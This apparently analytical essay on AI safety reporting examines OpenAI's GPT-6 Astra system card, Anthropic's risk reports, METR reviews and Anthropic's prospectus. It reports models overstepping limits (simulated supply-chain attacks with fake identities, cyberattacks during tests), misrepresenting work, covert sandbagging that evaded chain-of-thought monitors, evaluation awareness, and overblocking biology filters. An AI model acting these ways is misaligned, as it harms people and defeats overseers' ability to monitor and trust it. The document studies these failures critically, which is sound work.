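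The perfect score on ExploitBench is the most striking result but the least relevant to the Critical level, which concerns unknown flaws. The zero-days and the expert tests are directly relevant to the definition. However, the post describes success against one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI relied on judgement to conclude that the model had reached the Critical level. It does not state how many systems or what success rate would have been enough, only that the investigation "all together" led to its conclusion. The judgement was a cautious one, for which weaker evidence can be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this was the first time any model had been found to pose a Critical risk under the framework.

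The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do have numerical pass marks. Four of them relate to the High level, and Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three. The card gives these figures for three of the four:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
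| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The thresholds come from experts' scores. On the virology test, the 78th-percentile score among 36 specialists was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% as an estimate for the 80th percentile. Astra's training leads it to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score without making it less knowledgeable. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a correct answer, a conservative rule that can overstate a model's ability but not understate it. On the 60-question test in the last row, the rule adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers and lifts Astra over the threshold.

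OpenAI's classifications also depend on judgement. It says two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that it treats the model as High as a precaution. It found that Astra did not reach High for AI self-improvement, and three days after publishing that finding, it announced its automated research intern. The two statements are compatible, because High requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI also decides how to distinguish an intern's abilities from an engineer's.

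OpenAI's framework did not fully provide for this designation. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and it had specified detailed security controls only for High. The framework still required OpenAI to halt development until a Critical standard existed, but the company did not halt all development. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI also wrote that safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from mounting such attacks and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. This description does not include a measurable standard, though a sympathetic reader could take it as the missing specification.

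### The evidence for release

Once Astra reached Critical, its release depended on its safeguards. OpenAI relied partly on the model's own refusals to stop malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests worded to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, but the prompts were deliberately difficult and the released product has further filters. OpenAI published these rates without an efficacy threshold, so readers can see that refusals improved but cannot tell whether they met the company's own requirement.

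OpenAI also restricted access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use them, with customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, to follow. The restriction did not apply to the whole model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described on 3 September as the most capable it had "ever broadly deployed".

The other danger was that Astra itself would exceed its instructions. OpenAI tested this in several settings, mostly at the models' maximum reasoning effort.

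| Setting | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked an action | Retrying the action or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or an access barrier | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A cyber task is extremely hard | Attacking a planted target outside the task (a "honeypot") | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work, with the default rules on asking permission | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 8.0% | 3.0% |
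| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | A serious flag from an automatic monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the deception tests, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to admit that a search tool was missing ten times as often. The card presents all of these results as comparisons with Sol and gives no pass mark for them. The improvement also varied by setting. In office work without the rules on asking permission, the failure rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, a factor of more than five. With the rules, which users get by default, it fell by a factor of less than three.

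The coding simulation is the closest of these tests to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, replayed each conversation partway and let both models continue from there. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, and flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

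But the monitor detected misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the same card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. For example, if the monitor detected 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's (both rates are invented), the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%.

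Other results in the card support this concern. When OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment does not show whether Astra sandbags without being told to, but it makes any low score on a capability test less reassuring, because the score reflects a model's ability only if the model was trying.

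OpenAI said it had the confidence to release Astra all the same because the model had kept to its limits more reliably than Sol in the company's alignment tests. This is the clearest link in OpenAI's documents between a behaviour metric and the release. However, Sol was an earlier model and only at High. A Critical model can do more damage each time it oversteps, so Astra could fail less often than Sol and still pose a greater risk. OpenAI also said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but it did not say what the limit was.

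On 9 September, six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the card to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". To reduce confusion, it also removed a chart comparing metrics. On 22 September it noted that it had changed some of the alignment tests, and it published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This restatement allows a later model's scores to be compared with Astra's.

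### An outside test of the same behaviour

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and designed its own test of whether the model stays within its task. It gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use.

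Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its actions included inventing identities to deceive developers and making legitimate contributions to a project to gain trust before submitting harmful code.

OpenAI's honeypot test examined much the same behaviour and found no attacks. The tests' designs probably explain much of the difference. The honeypot test offered two planted targets, while AISI's simulation offered an apparently open internet with many ways to go wrong. OpenAI says its test provides limited evidence about other tasks. AISI also varied the instructions, which showed how much Astra's restraint depended on an explicit boundary, and ordinary users often leave boundaries unstated.

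The comparison with Sol also came out differently. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports figures that AISI published on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an attack outside its task in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. These figures do not refute OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned, because completing an attack takes both willingness and skill. Astra is more skilled, so it could complete more attacks even if it were less willing. But the harm to expect from a model depends on both its willingness and its skill.

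In AISI's test, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems. AISI notes, however, that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope in real incidents. Awareness of being tested also weakens favourable results. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and found that the model mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

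### Which version, and for how long

Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. OpenAI's use of near-final versions had already caused the dispute over o1, when the company replied that the later changes were too minor to matter. That is plausible for small changes, but an outsider with only the final model cannot check it. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether a change calls for a new assessment. One is required when an update has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

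Models change after release, but a system card mostly records results from launch. The Safety Evaluations Hub, OpenAI's public page of results since May 2025, could in principle fill this gap. However, its scores are only "one part" of the company's decisions, so readers can't tell from them why it released a model. Tracking results over a long period is also hard. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, graders and data have changed. It also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score.

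It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the Hub. In November 2026, the safety links on OpenAI's website led to a newer site called Deployment Safety, not to the Hub. The newer site carries the system cards and an October update on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This suggests that OpenAI has moved its regular reporting there.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the account is right, a behaviour metric stopped a release at a real cost to the company. That would be stronger evidence that OpenAI acts on such metrics than the release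 of GPT-6 Astra, where the results supported the company's existing plan.

The framework did not oblige OpenAI to publish the evidence. Its promise to disclose test results covers "major deployments", which do not include a model kept inside the company. OpenAI's safety news page listed no card for GPT-6.1 Astra from 7 October to 9 November. Without a card, there is no published table of scores, pass marks or comparison models like the one for GPT-6 Astra. The model may have done worse than GPT-6 Astra on the same tests, which would mean that alignment had slipped from one version to the next. It may also have matched GPT-6 Astra and failed a stricter standard, since OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

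OpenAI went ahead with other models in the series. It published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and by 10 November its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. GPT-6 Astra was still the only Astra on that list. OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model has greater evaluation awareness, which makes a good score for staying within its authorised scope harder to interpret.

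## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Early versions set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that design in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every few months, in which it argues at length about how dangerous its models are and rates each danger in words such as "very low".

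### From a trigger to a written argument

A trigger in the policy works only if a measurement can show that it has been met, and by early 2026 Anthropic was running short of measurements it trusted. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes on 10 February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy.

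Competition was another reason for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite concedes that the old policy made it easy to believe Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The writer also felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

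The new policy relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports. The roadmap lists the company's safety goals. By April 2026 Anthropic said it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are close to effort metrics. Anthropic uses the risk reports to assess the danger itself.

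Anthropic has amended the policy several times since the rewrite:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the AI research threshold as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
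| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons both changed between the first risk report in February and the second in August. The two reports' findings on these subjects therefore rest on different definitions, unless Anthropic also restates the February findings under the new ones.

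Critics object that a developer now judges its own argument. Anthropic always judged itself to some extent. In October 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and it judged the risk minimal each time. But the old policy stated in advance what would follow if a threshold was crossed, while under the new one the company also decides whether its argument is good enough to proceed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions.

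Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a similar criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, he points out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. If he is right, Anthropic can hold back a valuable model without a rule that forces it to. But much now depends on the judgement of the people in charge, since nobody outside the company could have said in February which result would end the delay.

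### The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Evidence that a model makes an existing recipe easier to follow is enough to establish CB-1. Judging whether a model has reached CB-2 requires estimating whether it can help people design a weapon that nobody has made before, which no safe test can measure directly.

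In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gives Anthropic's general reasons for caution about known weapons. He says the company has seen concerning results in "uplift" trials, which test how much a model helps people with dangerous work, and has blocked what may have been real attempts at misuse. Its models therefore run with strict classifiers, which are filters that block suspicious biology requests. Amodei admits that these filters stop so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors use the overblocking as a selling point.

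Once a company accepts that a model has reached CB-1, the safety of its release depends on whether those filters work. For eleven months, one of them left a gap that Anthropic did not notice. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed this in August and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During those months, the published rating rested partly on a safeguard that was not fully in place, which a better capability test would not have revealed.

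For CB-2, Anthropic has expert teams work on a research problem with the model's help, and graders assess their reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the more powerful model that Anthropic released in November. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other.

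The model appears to save experts a great deal of time. Doing 15 days of work in 16 hours is a speed-up of about 7.5 times, assuming eight-hour days. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of small variations on existing work and cites papers with only shallow relevance. It concluded that the model is highly capable of reviewing literature and analysing data but poorly calibrated about which ideas are new and which technical details matter. The low feasibility scores are stronger evidence against CB-2 than the time saved is for it, because producing a design faster does not make it better.

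Anthropic has not published a feasibility score or number of days that would count as reaching CB-2. It placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold partly because the model differed only modestly from an earlier one. This reasoning is sound for a single step but can fail over several. The estimate of time saved rose by 79% from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. Two more 79% increases would bring it to about 48 working days, and each model would again look like a moderate advance on the last. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but doubts that the method will detect when a model crosses the threshold.

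### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic also rates the risk that misalignment will cause serious harm. It rated this risk "very low" in its July card for Claude Opus 5, raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, and kept it at "low" in the September card for Opus 5.5.

| Document | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Very low but not negligible |
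| First risk report, February 2026 | Very low |
| Claude Sonnet 5 card, 30 June | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 card, 24 July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Second risk report, 14 August | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card, September | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 card, November | Low |

The qualifications in the table indicate that, by Anthropic's own account, risk was rising while the label stayed the same. Anthropic already considered Sonnet 5 riskier than its predecessors, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar caveat for Opus 5. The later change to "low" may therefore reflect a large increase in risk or a small final one that crossed a boundary, and the labels do not show which.

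In its log, Anthropic says the risk reports "quantify risk", but it gives the ratings in words. The eight claims behind the August report's case on misalignment are also in words. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe. Other claims cover known misalignment, misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberate tampering, and whether the company has thought of the right dangers, which it claims it has.

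Such words can describe very different risks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of hidden, severe misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the defences contain it, the chance that they fail to contain such misalignment is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.5%, the result is 0.2%. Most people would accept either reading, though one risk is ten times the other. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. A similar scale would let readers check over the years whether events Anthropic called very unlikely happened too often, though it would not make the estimates more accurate.

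The claims also depend on one another. If a model can hide its abilities during tests, its results are weaker evidence that it lacks strong covert capabilities, and its good behaviour in the same tests is less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges such links. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it presented the argument as a list of changes since the last version and reported that stronger covert capabilities weakened parts of two other claims. It kept the rating at "low" because it considered the conclusions "overdetermined", meaning that they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that it lets a company dismiss each small change and rely on an argument for too long. If Anthropic stated how much support a conclusion needs, readers could see how much extra support remained.

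Anthropic carries ratings forward in the same way when it compares models. It based its verdict on Opus 5 partly on the grounds that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Three weeks later, the August report rated the risk as "low" for a group of models that included Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but looser safeguards. An earlier critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, found the same weakness in that model's card, where some reassuring conclusions rest on a comparison or test that other findings in the card put in doubt. The critique argues that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

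SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent security incidents, in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The company's report allowed that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so Anthropic chose the more cautious of two defensible ratings, which counts in its favour. The incidents also seem to have raised the rating after the company's own pre-release tests had failed to.

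No public document appears to tie a delay, a cancelled release or a new safeguard to the change from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 with the new rating. According to Ryan, after the incidents Anthropic hardened its test environments, temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and began monitoring web-search tests in real time. Anthropic described these steps as a response to the incidents, and it would have had the same reasons to take them if the rating had stayed at "very low".

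### How an automated audit produces a score

Part of the evidence on misalignment comes from automated behavioural audits. The developer writes a scenario, such as a manager asking the model to help hide a missed safety inspection. A second AI model, the auditor, plays the manager and simulates the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can press harder, change its story or offer an excuse. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception or willingness to help with misuse. The developer repeats this over many scenarios, averages the scores for each quality and compares the averages with those of earlier models.

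The main advantage over a fixed list of questions is that the auditor can react and gradually escalate its requests, in thousands of conversations. The main disadvantage is that the score depends on two other models besides the one under test. Suppose a judge marks behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher marks for worse behaviour, and the new model behaves better than the old one in hard scenarios and equally well in ordinary ones. The figures in the table are all invented.

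| | Average in ordinary scenarios | Average in hard scenarios | Share of hard scenarios | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.2 | 4.0 | 20% | 1.76 |
| New model | 1.2 | 3.5 | 20% | 1.66 |
| New model, stricter judge | 1.2 | 4.5 | 20% | 1.86 |
| New model, more hard scenarios | 1.2 | 3.5 | 50% | 2.35 |

The new model scores better than the old one when the judge and scenarios stay the same. It looks worse than the old model if the new judge gives one more mark in hard scenarios, or if a larger share of the scenarios are hard. A lenient judge can make a model that has become worse look better. A new auditor that argues more skilfully will draw out more bad behaviour from the same model. To keep the comparison fair, the developer has to run the old model through the new audit or have the new judge score the old transcripts. Rescoring the old transcripts corrects only for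 a change of judge, because the old auditor wrote half of each conversation.

An average also hides rare events. If a model gets the lowest mark in 999 transcripts and the highest in one, its average is 1.009, which would look excellent even if the single failure were serious sabotage. The judge may also be biased, as with Claude's ratings of its own research work. In its November post on safety testing, Anthropic recommended that developers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document how they set up each test. Following this advice makes the judge's errors visible, but the choice of scenarios still limits what the audit can find.

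### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its August argument, but the concern predates the risk reports. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. The researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were being tested.

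By 2026 Anthropic was measuring this in its behavioural audits with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator uses these tools to examine each transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts at that level was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

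These shares are not comparable with the 20.6% from 2025, which comes from a different model, experiment and method. They also leave out some cases of recognition, because a transcript scores 5 or less if the model notices that it is in a test but the readings show no link between this and anything it does. The share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognises the test could therefore be well above 43%.

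How awareness changes the model's behaviour matters more for a safety rating, and cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all audit transcripts, that awareness affects 43% of them, and that the model never misbehaves in those. All of the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%. On these assumptions the audit understates the problem by less than half, which is tolerable for a rating as coarse as "low". But the calculation assumes that the scenarios the model recognises as tests are otherwise like the rest. If it recognises the most dangerous scenarios most easily, perhaps because they are the least realistic, the audit could miss a much larger share of the dangerous behaviour.

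A dispute between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to settle this from results alone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model they had tested and agreed that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models had improved through training or become better at noticing tests. To separate the two explanations, testers would need to change how strongly a model believes it is in a test while keeping the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

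### What METR could see and what it questioned

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and its access and terms varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the passages it planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted version. METR found the evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model already having been in use for weeks without a major incident.

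METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report. In the section on automated research, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Its argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In its May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

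A single answer can matter in a small survey. In a hypothetical survey where all ten respondents say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26%, by the formula used earlier for clean test runs. With nine answers the limit is 28%, and if the tenth person had said yes, the finding would no longer be unanimous. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then.

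METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR had relied on similar evidence in March. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, and METR was right to use it. But Anthropic did not have it when it released the model, and an argument that becomes convincing only after weeks of uneventful public use cannot justify a release.

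The review of the misalignment rating itself drew on the narrowest evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could examine the company's reasoning but had no underlying data to check it against. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

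Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. METR states that nothing was redacted and that it made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, none of them to its conclusions. That is reassuring about the published text, but a right of veto still weakens a series of reviews as evidence, because readers cannot know whether a harsher one would have been published. The policy also allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review, a route that Anthropic's management does not control. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so when the August report came out.

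METR had far better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November together with its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data, interviewed employees and compared the public risk report with a private version. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had said in August that they had not. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

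Better access thus led METR to a less reassuring finding, though the two autumn reviews covered different subjects and the misalignment section might have held up under the same scrutiny. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted passages. The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

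Co-founder McCandlish gave Anthropic's public reply, which concerned the November reports. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions made it harder for others to "check METR's work". He said Anthropic had withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it also means that outsiders are least likely to see the evidence most relevant to the threshold.

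A few days later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic still said that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. It estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave 2 or higher. Mowshowitz objected that this evidence could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

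## Safety claims in Anthropic's stock market prospectus

Anthropic was addressing investors in November because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. A company that does this in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator. Most of that document is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks to possible buyers. Shareholders can sue for their losses much more easily over a serious falsehood in a prospectus than over one in a system card.

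Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June 2026, published the statement on 26 October and amended it in November. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. According to Anthropic's announcement, the sale closed two days later at 1.127 billion shares. At $83 each, that comes to about $93.5 billion.

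### What Anthropic counts and what it describes

Reporters and analysts found plenty of figures in the filing, but few of them concern safety.

| Subject | What Anthropic gives investors |
|---|---|
| Customers who broke its terms of service | 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue |
| Code written by Claude | 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September |
| Code per engineer | 45 times as much per day in the third quarter as in 2024 |
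| Harmful behaviour by its models | A statement that it has happened and may happen again |
| Models' awareness of tests | A warning that it limits safety assessment |
| Defences against misuse | A description of guardrails and restricted access programmes |
| Release decisions | A description of a case-by-case review |
| Spending on safety | No figure in the September draft |

The first three rows come from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which covers an amended version of the prospectus. The estimate of revenue from rule-breaking customers is the closest of the three to a safety metric. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so 5% to 7% of that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to Mint, the estimate probably includes other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Such copying hurts Anthropic commercially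 and can be dangerous if the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

However, a share of revenue weights customers by how much they pay. A laboratory that spends $10 million on copying Claude counts 50,000 times as much as someone who spends $200 looking for help with a weapon. If Anthropic blocked a few large copiers, the figure could halve without any change in the most dangerous misuse. The estimate also depends on how well Anthropic detects violations. Disclosing it is still useful because investors can see how much income strict enforcement would put at risk, and therefore how strong the temptation is to enforce the terms slowly.

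The two coding figures measure output. Anthropic estimated in the Mythos 5.2 card that research had sped up by a factor of less than two, so 45 times as much code per engineer has not produced 45 times as much progress. The 90% figure is also hard to compare with the company's figure for May, because "contributions" may cover more than merged code.

Anthropic mostly describes the dangers of its models in words rather than numbers. Mint counts 88 risk factors, and in the first Anthropic warns that its models have already acted in ways it did not intend and may do so again, sometimes causing harm without any instruction from a person. Anthropic cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

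Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the draft's most important warning for readers of safety metrics, which is that models' potential awareness of Anthropic's evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This limitation applies to every favourable behaviour score the company publishes. The word "potential" understates what Anthropic already knew, because its audits of Claude Opus 5 had linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in about a third of transcripts. That share would give investors a much better idea of the size of the limitation than the word "significant" does.

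Anthropic also warns that its tests may miss problems. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that using AI to build AI could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and could produce new models too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them properly. If dangerous abilities can go unnoticed until after release, good test results before release are weaker evidence of safety, and the company depends more on monitoring how people use the model.

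### The missing budget and the 6% figure

Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and tells investors that the returns on it are unclear. It says it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in the September draft. Accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not to break it down by purpose. Without a figure for safety, investors can't tell whether its share of the budget is rising or falling.

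The limit on Anthropic's funds is clearer from its long-term commitments than from this year's accounts. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion.

Anthropic published the nearest substitute for a safety budget separately in September, reporting that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Wang and Soni repeat the figure but don't explain the choice of week. A single week may be unrepresentative, because a laboratory's computing needs can change sharply when a training run begins or a release approaches. The definition of safety work matters just as much, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but is also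 part of making a product that companies will buy. The table shows the effect of such choices on an invented laboratory.

| Invented case | Safety work (units) | Total (units) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample week | 60 | 1,000 | 6.0% |
| A large training run has begun | 60 | 1,500 | 4.0% |
| Safety staff run extra tests before a release | 120 | 1,060 | 11.3% |
| Sample week, counting refusal training as safety work | 110 | 1,000 | 11.0% |
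| Sample week, adding the computing used to serve customers | 60 | 2,000 | 3.0% |

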